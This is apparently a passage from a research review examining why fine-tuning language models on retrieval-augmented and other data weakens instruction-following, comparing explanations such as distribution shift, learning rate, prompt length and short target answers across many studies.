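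Scores on these multiple-choice tests hardly changed in Huang and colleagues' Qwen models, so their finding that knowledge survives doesn't extend to every kind of training on documents. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the loss to training on a single objective with no general data, and they don't regard it as evidence that retrieval and text generation conflict. The test conditions may have added to the loss, because the model processed each document separately during training but used ordinary attention on the benchmarks, where every token can draw on all earlier ones. Gollapudi and colleagues didn't test instruction-following.

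*Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) is the strongest contrary case. The team rewrote 3,515 public documents, changing names and numbers so that a model could not answer questions about them from memory. They kept a question for training only if a large teacher model met at least 60% of the question's grading criteria with the document in the prompt and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 percentage points. They then trained the student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for three passes over 9,625 examples of the teacher's reasoning and answers.

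On IFBench, a newer and harder test of checkable constraints, the student's score rose from 57.7 to 71.7. Its IFEval score had little room to improve and rose from 94.2 to 95.1, and it gained 3.3 points on a third instruction-following test, AdvancedIF. The baseline was a finished model that already followed instructions well, so these gains are more informative than the rise in IFEval scores that Dong and colleagues saw in base models. Among the knowledge tests, the only clear sign of forgetting was a small drop, from 20.9 to 18.7, on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions.

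The content of the examples may explain the gain. Each question came with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), which might give the model a role. It also had at least seven grading criteria, some of which could concern the role or the format of the answer. The teacher's answers would therefore often have shown how to follow such instructions while reading a long document. The teacher was also far larger than the student, and the targets included its reasoning, so the student may have learned to plan its answers better. Unlike in RAG training, the document was always the right one, so the student never had to ignore a distractor or decline to answer.

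When the team added reinforcement learning, with the grading criteria as the reward, the score on IFEval rose slightly further to 95.9, but the score on IFBench fell to 69.3, still 11.6 points above the original model.

IFEval scores can also stay level while other abilities get worse. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven instruction-trained models on legal or medical data mixed with general instructions. They studied fine-tuning in general rather than RAG training, but their tests cover far more than those in the other studies. After legal training, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.7% higher on IFEval, while its multilingual robustness, measured on mathematics and other tasks in several languages, fell by 16.4%. These changes are relative, so a 16.4% fall would take a score of 80 to about 67.

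Other models did lose instruction-following. After supervised training on the legal mixture, scores on IFEval and a similar benchmark, FollowBench, fell by 13.5% for Llama, 2.9% for Gemma and 2.1% for Qwen, averaged over model sizes. But in CRAG training, Qwen lost the most and Llama lost little. Neither family seems generally more fragile, which supports the earlier suggestion that the match between model and dataset matters.

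Thede and colleagues also found little change in how well the models followed requests about punctuation, letter case and the language of the answer. Answers to open-ended requests became much shorter, and a measure of verbosity fell by 35.8% for Llama and 39.3% for Gemma. Shorter answers can't by themselves explain why Llama lost so much of its instruction-following, since Gemma kept nearly all of its own.

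The legal content did not seem to be responsible either. When Thede and colleagues trained their medium-sized models on the same amount of general instruction data instead, instruction-following was slightly worse than with the legal data. They conclude that forgetting depends on finer properties of the data than its subject.

*Industrial-Instruction* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both fine-tuned on questions generated from Panasonic's technical reports. The version trained on data written by Claude Opus 4.6 matched or slightly exceeded the original model's MMLU score in every category but one. The balance of gains and losses was much less favourable for the version trained on data written by a smaller Qwen model. The Claude data were of higher quality, so it is unclear whether correctness, style or something else made the difference.

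### Models that learn to search by reinforcement learning

Many developers now use reinforcement learning (RL) to train models to write their own search queries. The model makes its own attempts at a task, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. No published IFEval result appears to exist for a model trained to search this way.

The usual tests wouldn't detect a loss. *Search-R1* (2025), for example, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia, and evaluated them by exact match on seven question-answering datasets. Exact match only checks whether the final answer is the same as a reference answer, so a model could become unable to write three bullet points when asked and still get the same score.

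The closest finding concerns safety. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that RL training for search weakened the safe behaviour that models had learned in instruction training. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from keeping to a word limit, so this doesn't show that the models also got worse at following format instructions.

Results for other tasks suggest that RL might do less harm than supervised training. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares the two as ways of teaching a model to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. In a simulated household, IFEval scores fell by 2.95 points after supervised training and 2.02 after RL. In customer-service tasks, they fell by 2.39 and 1.10 points, respectively. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since a single IFEval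 score has a standard error of up to two points. The methods differed more clearly on knowledge, at least in the household, where supervised training lowered the score on a revised version of MMLU by 10.1 points and RL by 2.4.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a far larger gap on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's chat answers to those of GPT-4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 41.6% of the comparisons before training, 11.6% after supervised training on MMLU questions, and 41.2% after RL on the same task. AlpacaEval measures overall answer quality and doesn't check whether answers meet specific constraints, but a 30-point drop would probably affect how well the model follows many kinds of instruction.

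RL-trained models can still lose instruction-following at a later stage. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) combined the weights of several RL-trained agents into one model. For agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, every merging method lowered IFEval scores relative to the original model, some by more than 10 points. Those losses include the effect of merging, so they don't measure the effect of the training alone.

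Models trained to search may not retain their instruction-following as well as the RL models in the first two comparisons, because a search model usually receives retrieved passages in the middle of its own output and its reward often depends only on a short final answer. Running IFEval on a published search model before and after training would be an easy way to test this.

The table below collects the main results. Changes are in points unless marked as relative.

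| Study | Model | Training data | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Mistral-7B (base) | Chats, and questions with documents | FollowRAG constraints | −6.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen1.5-7B (base) | Same | FollowRAG constraints | −13.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen1.5-14B (base) | Same | FollowRAG constraints | −12.2 |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama3-8B (base) | Same | FollowRAG constraints | +9.8 |
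| Dong and colleagues | All four | Same | IFEval | +2.9 to +11.3 |
| Bhushan and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Questions on two manuals, with documents | Average of four general benchmarks | −5.4 and −4.8 |
| Bhushan and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Same questions, without documents | Average of four general benchmarks | −5.7 and −5.6 |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | Queries answered with document codes | MMLU; HellaSwag | −6.6; −9.0 |
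| *Learning to Learn from Context* | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Questions on rewritten documents | IFBench; IFEval | +14.0; +0.9 |
| Thede and colleagues | Qwen3-Next-80B | Legal and general instructions | IFEval; multilingual robustness | +0.7%; −16.4% (relative) |
| Thede and colleagues | Llama models, averaged | Legal and general instructions | IFEval and FollowBench | −13.5% (relative) |
| *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* | Two RL-trained agents | Household and customer-service tasks | IFEval | −2.0 and −1.1 |

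## Does distribution shift cause the loss?

Huang and colleagues blame the fall in instruction-following on distribution shift. Spelled out, their explanation is a chain of three steps:

1. The target answers are unlike what the model would have written, so training has to make large updates to the weights.
2. Those updates also change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, such as the request for three bullet points about Rome.
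3. With altered predictions, the model follows instructions less well.

The last step is true almost by definition, because a model whose output distribution on the Rome prompt hasn't changed will answer it as well as before. Any real drop on IFEval therefore involves some shift on IFEval's prompts. A stronger claim, and one worth testing, is that the size of the shift measured on prompts outside IFEval determines how much instruction-following the model loses. If so, a developer could monitor and limit the shift during training without testing every old skill.

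### Do unfamiliar answers do more damage?

Prashant and colleagues derive a limit on how much forgetting a single update can cause. The limit grows with the learning rate multiplied by the square root of the loss on that batch. In the Oberoi example, the loss on "Delhi" fell from 1.61 to 0.69 after some training, which lowers the limit by about a third at the same learning rate. The limit is therefore higher for answers to which the model assigns low probability, although the actual forgetting could be far below it.

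*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests this more directly by varying how familiar the model is with the fine-tuning data. One group of models had a small share of specialised text in its pretraining data (the huge general collection used for initial training), and another group had none. Both groups predicted general text about equally well after pretraining. Fine-tuning on the specialised subject then did less harm to general-text prediction in the first group, which started with a lower loss on that subject and had less to learn. This supports the first step of the chain, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes models worse at following instructions about word limits or bullet points.

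A comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also suggests that distribution shift causes the loss. After supervised training on answers written by Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which the paper attributes to the closer match between the two Qwen models. But Gemma had already had instruction training and Qwen3-14B-Base had not, so Gemma may have forgotten more because it had more to lose.

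Huang and colleagues' own experiments don't test this step, because they don't report the distribution gap.

### The ten-epoch run and the LoRA ranks

The 23-point loss on IFEval came from a single pass over the CRAG data. In a separate run, Huang and colleagues made ten passes. As LoRA training went on, the KL divergence from the original model and the CRAG score rose, while the IFEval score fell sharply. They conclude that the distribution shift caused the forgetting.

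All three quantities depend on how long the model has been training, as do the number of updates, the distance the weights have moved and the number of CRAG answers the model has memorised. Memorisation is a real possibility here because the CRAG score in this run came from the training examples. Anything that grows steadily during training would correlate strongly with the IFEval score, so a correlation across the epochs of one run can't show which of these changes caused the loss.

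The KL divergence in the figure most likely measures how far the model's predictions moved on CRAG's questions and retrieved documents. The plotted quantity, "KL Loss", has the same name as the penalty that Huang and colleagues define on the prompt tokens. The caption describes a shift in "model output logits", which sounds like the model's answers, but a model outputs logits for the prompt too. If the figure does cover only the prompt, the measurement includes no answer tokens from either CRAG or IFEval.

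This makes the run more informative about the middle of the chain. The training loss doesn't score the prompt tokens, so predictions on them could change only as a side effect of learning the answers. Training on answers evidently disturbs predictions on other text. But that text was part of the training prompts, and a request about Rome is much less similar to the training data.

The experiment on LoRA's rank avoids the problem of time by comparing separate models. Huang and colleagues found that IFEval scores fell consistently as they raised the rank, while performance on the RAG task improved up to a point and then got worse. They attribute the fall on IFEval to a larger shift, made possible by more trainable parameters, but they don't describe measuring KL at each rank, so the larger shift is inferred. A higher rank could also have let the model learn CRAG's answer style more thoroughly.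 Changing the rank can also change the effective size of each update, depending on how the software scales LoRA's correction.

### What happens when training penalises the shift?

SelfAug provides better evidence than a correlation because it is an intervention that adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the prompt tokens. With the penalty, the KL divergence in the ten-epoch run stayed low and IFEval fell much less, while performance on the CRAG training set was no worse. In the main CRAG experiment, the penalty raised the IFEval score from 48.80% to 62.11%, recovering 13.3 of the 23.1 points lost. A heavier penalty recovered more of the loss.

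So limiting the shift on CRAG's prompts protects the IFEval score, at least in part. But any penalty that limits how much training changes the model might do the same. Huang and colleagues also tried a penalty on the weights, which pushes LoRA's correction to be orthogonal to the original weights and doesn't use the model's predictions. It restored the IFEval score slightly more than SelfAug after CRAG training (63.77%) and clearly more after RAG-Instruct training (73.20% against 68.02%). The weight penalty may have reduced the shift too, but they report no KL divergence for it.

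The model learned less with the weight penalty than with SelfAug. On CRAG, it scored 2.40 with the weight penalty, 8.76 with plain LoRA and 10.94 with SelfAug. Learning less might explain why the weight penalty protected instruction-following, but it can't easily explain why SelfAug did.

When Huang and colleagues penalised changes inside the network instead of at its output, IFEval scores stayed between 47.13% and 51.02%, close to plain LoRA's 48.80%. Even the version that covered all the layers failed, though a network that reproduced every layer's original values exactly would also reproduce its original predictions. This suggests that the internal penalties were too weak, or badly scaled, to hold the model in place. They would need tuning before the comparison could show much about whether a penalty must act on the output distribution or whether general regularisation is enough.

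A KL penalty doesn't always work, either. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal taught instruction-trained models new facts from plain documents. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 invented news passages lowered the models' IFEval scores by roughly 8 to 15 points, and the drop was about as large with KL regularisation. This may be because the training loss covered every token of the documents. If the penalty covered the same tokens, it opposed the changes needed to reduce the training loss. SelfAug avoids this conflict by applying the penalty to the prompt and the training loss to the answer.

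Whether a penalty works may therefore depend on the text it is applied to. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Penalising the KL divergence on general text resembling the model's pretraining data almost eliminated forgetting, measured by average accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning).

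In a control experiment, the model trained on the same general text with the ordinary loss, which rewards predicting the text rather than keeping the old predictions. It forgot more than it did with no general text. Keeping the old predictions explains the difference between the two losses, while extra data and extra constraints don't. None of the three tests measures instruction-following, so the experiment would need to be repeated with IFEval to check whether the result holds there.

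### The broader test in "RL's Razor"

The most thorough attempt to link shift and forgetting is *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. They wanted to know why reinforcement learning damages old skills less than supervised fine-tuning. They define the shift as the average, over prompts x from the new task, of

KL(original(· | x), tuned(· | x))

where each distribution covers the model's possible responses to x. The original model comes first, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' order. This version also concerns responses, while SelfAug's divergence concerns prompt tokens, so the two papers' figures describe different quantities.

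Training a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues did most of their controlled work on a small image network. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and used its accuracy on clothing to measure forgetting.

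Because the marking rule was loose, Shenfeld and colleagues could train on sets of labels that were all correct but differed in how far they were from the network's existing predictions. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives a probability of 0.5 to the label "4", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to "3". One set of training labels used "0" for every even digit, a label to which this network gives no probability. The closest fully correct distribution drops "3", which is odd, and rescales the rest, giving 0.625 to "4" and 0.375 to "8". They call labels drawn from this distribution the oracle.

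At the same accuracy on digits, supervised training on the oracle labels kept more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did, while supervised training on the arbitrary labels kept less. The pictures and the marking rule were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that unfamiliar targets cause forgetting, at least in a small network.

Across roughly 500 runs and checkpoints for each method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, whichever method or labels had produced the model. A quadratic curve gave an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Other measures did worse:

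| Measure of change, image network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance (L2) measure of the output change | 0.56 |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The order of the two distributions barely mattered, so Huang and colleagues' choice of the other order is not a serious concern.

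Shenfeld and colleagues also looked at single updates. Updates that moved the network furthest on the digits tended to point in a direction that raised its loss on clothing. The middle of the chain requires this interference, though they say they can't explain the mechanism behind it.

The fit was looser for language models, with an R² of 0.71 when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They attribute the remaining scatter to noisy estimates because the errors around the curve average zero. But the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this average can't show whether the scatter comes from noise or a missing cause. IFEval was only one of the six benchmarks in their measure of forgetting, and none of the training tasks involved retrieved documents, so the R² for the loss of instruction-following after RAG training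 could be higher or lower.

### Later tests and theory

*Retaining by Doing*, by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reports a less favourable result from a smaller check. They estimated the same KL divergence for 18 trained models, one for each combination of two small instruction-trained starting models, three tasks and three training methods. Its correlation with the average drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line through the points would account for only about 27% of the variation.

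Some individual results do not fit the hypothesis that greater divergence causes greater loss. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on MMLU questions, lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned from its own correct answers (divergence 39.3), but 28.9 points when it learned from a larger model's answers (divergence 48.4). The mismatch was greater when comparing different training tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0 points after training on MMLU (divergence 3.0), but 6.2 points after training on instructions (divergence 47.8).

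The scale of the divergence figures may be part of the problem. They reach 1,255 for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, so they are presumably sums over whole answers, which longer answers would inflate. Yet leaving out Countdown raises the correlation only to about 0.61, calculated from the published values. The divergence did reliably separate reinforcement learning from supervised training. The models trained with reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence on every task and lost at most 1.6 points. But the two kinds of training differ in many other ways, so this contrast is weaker evidence that distribution shift causes the loss than a good ranking of the supervised runs would have been.

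Even that pattern has at least one exception. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger output divergence than its supervised counterpart but kept more of its earlier ability.

Theory helps explain why the results are so mixed. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an old task's text limits how much performance on that task can fall. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, illustrates this kind of limit. It implies that the probability of passing an IFEval prompt can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. If that divergence is 0.02 nats, the probability can change by at most 0.1. If a 200-token answer diverges by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 nats and the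 limit is 1, so the inequality allows any change.

In RAG training, then, a small shift on ordinary requests guarantees that instruction-following survives, though it may also survive a large one. The guarantee requires measuring the shift on those ordinary requests. According to the same paper, limiting the shift on new-task data prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old, and a question with five web pages attached is not obviously close to a request about Rome.

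Other theoretical work offers limited support. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of an old kind of output and a new kind, and proves that supervised training on new data alone pushes the weight of the old kind to zero. But this mixture has no prompts, so old and new outputs have to compete for the same probability. A language model could in principle answer the Oberoi question in one word and still write three bullet points about Rome. The theorem therefore assumes the interference that the hypothesis needs to explain. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) likewise assumes the link between KL divergence and forgetting and derives further results from it, so it doesn't independently confirm that link.

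### Is the learning rate the real driver?

Joshi and colleagues produced the clearest evidence that training settings matter. In their tool-use experiment, two combinations of settings taught the task about equally well from the same examples but affected instruction-following very differently. The IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 69.9% with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, but to 40.1% with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64. (These are loose scores counted by instruction, so they aren't comparable with Huang and colleagues' figures.) The target answers, and therefore the distribution gap, were the same in both cases, so a wide gap is not enough to cause a large loss.

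Shift could still be the cause, because a higher learning rate usually moves a model further. The two explanations would then agree, with the higher rate causing damage by increasing the shift. Joshi and colleagues could have checked this by measuring the KL divergence of both models, but they don't report it. They tested two possible warning signs, how far the weights had moved and the loss on the new task, but neither noticeably distinguished the damaging runs from the harmless ones. The result for the weights fits the table from *RL's Razor*, in which weight changes were poor predictors.

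Marek and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They took tiny models pretrained on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish text. A high learning rate alone made the models forget much more English, but mixing English text into the training let them learn quickly at a high rate with little forgetting. So a high rate does limited harm if something preserves the model's old predictions. However, they measured forgetting as the loss on English text, which preserving the model's predictions of English is bound to keep low. The result would be more informative if they had measured a skill such as keeping to a word limit.

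Lower learning rates don't always help, either. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the lower of two rates did more damage to Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score. This result counts against the learning-rate explanation. It also counts against the distribution-shift explanation if the lower rate shifted the model less on ordinary requests, as would be expected, but the paper's results table doesn't report the KL divergence needed to check this. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also treats forgetting as an optimisation problem, in contrast to the view that a model of limited size can't fit both old and new data.

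### Why the average can mislead

KL divergence reduces a great many changes to a single number, and instruction-following can depend on very few of them. Suppose the original model answers the Rome prompt in 100 tokens. After the third bullet point, it gives a probability of 0.95 to stopping and 0.05 to adding a fourth. Now consider two tuned models:

- The first has changed only at that point, where it now stops with a probability of 0.05 and adds a fourth bullet with a probability of 0.95. The divergence there is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.65 nats.
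- The second has changed only its choice of synonyms. At each of 12 places, where the original model preferred one word to another by 0.8 to 0.2, it now picks either with equal probability. Each place contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22 nats, or about 2.68 in total.

Both models have shifted by an average of just under 0.03 nats per token over the 100 tokens. Yet the first now fails the prompt about 95% of the time, while the second passes as often as the original.

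RAG data make the problem worse because retrieved documents can run to thousands of tokens, so an average over the prompt mostly reflects how well the model predicts web text. The average leaves out the points where an answer starts a list, begins a new line or ends. SelfAug's success suggests that keeping the model's predictions on documents stable also stabilizes its decisions at these points, but measuring KL divergence on the documents can't confirm this.

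The direction of a shift may also matter as much as its size. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning most damaged the skills that had gained most from post-training, such as following instructions and solving mathematics problems, with a correlation of about 0.9. They conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its behaviour before post-training. A shift of the same size in another direction might not weaken instruction-following.

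### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive test would vary the data and the size of the shift separately. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it could consist of three comparisons:

| Models to compare | What to hold equal | If the size of the shift causes the loss | If something else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG training at several learning rates | Training data and final CRAG score | IFEval falls as KL divergence rises | IFEval varies without regard to KL divergence |
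| CRAG with documents, CRAG without documents, and ordinary conversations | KL divergence | All lose the same amount on IFEval | The loss depends on the dataset |
| CRAG training with an output penalty, a weight penalty or a low learning rate | Training data and KL divergence | All lose the same amount on IFEval | One method protects IFEval better than the others |

Comparing the penalties would show whether SelfAug works by limiting the shift or by regularising the model in some other way. To find out whether retrieved documents do any harm beyond the shift they produce, we would compare the datasets.

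To match the models by KL divergence, researchers would need to measure it on answers to ordinary requests outside IFEval. Measuring it on IFEval prompts would make the claim nearly circular again, and measuring it only on CRAG prompts might miss the changes that matter. They should also report the divergence separately for the tokens that determine an answer's format, including the marker that ends the answer, and repeat each run several times.

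Part of this would need no further training if Joshi and colleagues kept their models' weights. They have already trained pairs of models on the same data. The models in each pair score nearly the same on the new task but very differently on IFEval, so the remaining step would be to measure the KL divergence of each pair.

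## Why would training on retrieved documents disturb instruction-following?

If distribution shift causes the loss of instruction-following, something in the training data must cause the shift. RAG examples differ from ordinary requests in several ways that could matter. The model may have had little earlier training on retrieved documents, the prompts are long, and the target answers are often short and similar. More than one of these differences could contribute, but they lead to different predictions.

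### Little earlier practice with documents

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of instruction-following to a gap in general instruction tuning (the training that turns a base model into an assistant), which doesn't teach a model to work with retrieved documents. In their account, RAG training then has to build a new skill, which moves the model far from its original predictions. If they are right, a model already trained on retrieved documents should lose less instruction-following when trained on CRAG.

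*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024), which describes the model family used in their main experiments, partly supports the premise. It reports more than a million fine-tuning examples and improvements in eight areas: long answers, mathematics, code, instruction-following, structured data, logical reasoning, transfer between languages and robustness to different system prompts. Retrieval is not among them, but the list covers the main improvements and may leave out other data. The work on structured data also included answering questions about tables and verifying facts, so Qwen2.5 was trained to some extent on answering from supplied material, though perhaps not from search results.

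The Qwen2.5 models were also trained directly on the kind of task in IFEval. The Qwen Team had language models write instructions together with code to check the answers, then used the results of those checks to select training examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, so this kind of instruction-following may be especially vulnerable.

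Some newer models are trained to use retrieved documents. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), RAG is one of more than 20 tasks in the general reinforcement learning stage. However, only the largest Qwen3 models went through all four stages of post-training. The smaller ones learned mainly by imitating larger models, so they would have learned to use retrieved documents indirectly.

Specialised search agents get much more training. *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on records of searches, with up to 200 tool calls per record and a context window of about 256,000 tokens. Other search agents of similar size also had continued pretraining and reinforcement learning.

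If missing practice is the main cause, the figures for Qwen2.5 may overstate the risk for models that have had that practice. The evidence for this is thin, because although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got better at following instructions when the AllSpark Team trained it on documents, many of the training examples probably also showed how to follow instructions. Researchers could test the explanation properly by giving one base model two versions of instruction tuning, identical except that one includes retrieved documents, and then training both resulting models on CRAG. No one appears to have published such a test.

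### The milder effect of maths and code

Huang and colleagues found a milder loss of instruction-following after training Qwen on maths and code, and SelfAug prevented it. The milder loss fits the missing-practice explanation, since they describe both tasks as having low distribution shift. The Qwen Team confirm that the model already knew such material, because they used data from their specialised maths and coding models in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But Huang and colleagues don't report a KL divergence for either task, so the low shift is an assumption.

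The comparison can't show that practice made the difference. Maths and coding examples usually have much shorter prompts than CRAG's and much longer answers than "Delhi". A model trained on them doesn't have to search through web pages, and it still gets practice at writing long answers. All three explanations therefore predict a milder loss of instruction-following.

Training on unfamiliar data without retrieved documents is a more useful comparison. When Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instructions in Galician, its IFEval score fell by 45.6 points, more than in any of the RAG experiments described so far. This result supports the idea that unfamiliar tasks do more damage. It also counts against Huang and colleagues' claim that forgetting is most severe in RAG, at least as a general rule.

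### Long prompts

A model answering from several thousand tokens of web text must find a few relevant words and ignore the rest. It does this through attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. RAG training may adjust the weights that control attention to suit long documents, and those same weights determine how strongly "exactly three bullet points" affects the answer to the Rome prompt. If this is the cause, longer training prompts should weaken instruction-following more, even when the questions and answers stay the same.

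Huang and colleagues tested this by adding more documents to the training examples. These are the IFEval scores after training, compared with 71.90% for the original model:

| Average prompt length in training | LoRA | LoRA with SelfAug |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 58.23 | 63.03 |
| 4,000 tokens | 56.19 | 62.48 |
| 6,000 tokens | 52.87 | 55.82 |
| 8,000 tokens | 50.28 | 57.67 |

With plain LoRA, the model trained on the longest prompts passed 43 fewer IFEval prompts than the one trained on the shortest. The drop from each prompt length to the next is small enough to be due to chance, but the score fell every time, so length probably matters.

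Prompt length doesn't explain most of the loss, however. The model trained on 2,000-token prompts lost 13.7 points, nearly two-thirds of the 21.6 points lost at 8,000 tokens. A straight line through the four scores would reach about 61% at a length of zero, roughly 11 points below the original model's score. This rough extrapolation suggests that something other than length causes much of the loss.

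Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to a distribution shift that grows with prompt length, but they don't report KL divergence for any of the four lengths. If a growing shift were responsible, one might expect SelfAug, which limits the shift, to help more as prompts got longer. It recovered 4.8, 6.3, 3.0 and 7.4 points, which is too uneven to show whether their explanation is right.

Besides lengthening the prompts, the extra documents gave the model more distractors to ignore and may have made the prompts more likely to contain the answer. Padding the prompts with neutral text instead would isolate the effect of length. Bhushan and colleagues found that models lost about as much general ability without documents as with them, which is another reason to doubt that long prompts are the main cause.

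### What long-context training does to short tasks

Research on extending context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) seems at first to offer stronger support. Dong, Li and colleagues (*LongReD*, 2025) extended Llama-3-8B's window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model's average score on short-text benchmarks fell from 55.16 to 51.00, and more than half of that drop came from coding, where the score fell from 41.20 to 29.32.

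But extending a context window involves changing the model's positional encoding, which is how it represents each token's position. This change alone lowered the average similarity between the original and modified models' internal values to 0.92 (identical values would give 1), and training on long text then raised it to 0.95. RAG training normally doesn't change the positional encoding. Context extension also computes the loss on every token of the long text, while RAG training normally computes it only on the answer.

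Long prompts were probably not new to Qwen2.5 either. The Qwen Team fine-tuned it with a sequence length of 32,768 tokens, four times the longest average prompt length in the CRAG experiment. Most examples may have been much shorter, but the model could handle prompts well over 8,000 tokens.

Other results in *LongReD* do resemble forgetting in RAG training. Short-task scores recovered during the first few dozen updates and then gradually fell. Adding short text did not reliably help. In one experiment, replacing half of the long text with short text raised scores on all four benchmarks, including MMLU from 62.0 to 62.5 and HumanEval from 14.0 to 16.5. In the main comparison, though, mixing lengths gave a lower average than long text alone, 45.86 against 51.00, because reading comprehension fell sharply.

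Supervised fine-tuning on long examples can even work better than fine-tuning on short ones. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, started from a version of Llama-3-8B that already had a window of 512,000 tokens. They trained it on five different datasets, using a billion tokens each time, and averaged its scores on nine short benchmarks:

| Training data | Type | Average on short tasks |
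|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | Short | 53.41 |
| Tulu-v2 | Short | 57.48 |
| LongAlpaca | Long | 58.20 |
| LongMIT | Long | 57.83 |
| ChatQA2 | Long | 58.33 |

ChatQA2, which includes questions with long documents, is the closest of these to RAG training, and it had the highest average. When Zheng, Li and colleagues swapped attention weights between the UltraChat and ChatQA2 models, the UltraChat model's score on GSM8K's short maths problems rose from 54.7% to 67.8%. Learning to read long documents evidently doesn't have to weaken attention on short prompts.

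This result may be based on as few as 64 questions, since all five GSM8K scores in the main comparison are multiples of 1/64. In that case, the two models differed by only nine answers before the swap. The experiment compares datasets with one another and doesn't show how much the model lost through fine-tuning. It also didn't include IFEval, so it could have missed a model getting worse at keeping to a word limit while improving at maths.

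### Short, uniform answers

The answers in the training examples may weaken instruction-following more than the retrieved documents do. If every example resembles the Oberoi question, the model learns to give a brief fact and stop. No example includes a request for a particular format, so the training loss never penalises the model for ignoring one. If the model carried this habit over to ordinary prompts, it might answer the Rome question with "Mild weather and fewer tourists".

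That reply contains no commas, but it also has no bullet points. Short answers should therefore mainly violate instructions that require length or structure, such as a minimum word count, and should still comply with bans on commas or capital letters. Huang and colleagues could check this by breaking down their IFEval scores by type of instruction. If this explanation is right, longer and more varied target answers should also do less harm, even with the same questions and documents.

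Misrahi and colleagues came close to testing the second prediction in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025). They used LoRA to train three instruction-tuned models on about 450,000 general questions, most of them with very short answers. Each prompt contained five passages of at most 128 tokens each, so the documents added no more than 640 tokens. A language model then judged whether the trained models' answers were correct:

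| Model | Web-search questions, before → after | Long-form questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.65 → 0.53 |

All three models improved on questions with short answers but got worse on questions that needed long ones. The prompts were far too short for prompt length to convincingly explain the decline.

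Misrahi and colleagues then replaced the short answers with fuller ones that Mistral-7B had written from the same documents. Scores fell slightly on general questions but improved in all the other domains, and were the best overall. With the correct document in the prompt, Llama-3-8B answered 78% of biomedical questions correctly before training, 75% after training on short answers and 81% after training on the fuller ones. They suggest that short answers force a model away from its natural way of writing, while fuller answers let it focus on using the documents.

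They also restricted LoRA to the weights that determine where attention goes. This protected long-form performance better than the other versions of LoRA when the model was trained on short answers, but all the versions performed about equally well when it was trained on Mistral's answers. This fits the idea that much of the damage comes from learning a style of answer, since changing only the attention-directing weights gives the model less room to learn one.

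The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because Mistral's answers also contained explanations and reasoning. Misrahi and colleagues also didn't report an IFEval score in their main results. The claim that short answers cause the loss of instruction-following in RAG training is therefore an inference, and no RAG study appears to have tested it by varying only the answers and measuring the effect on IFEval.

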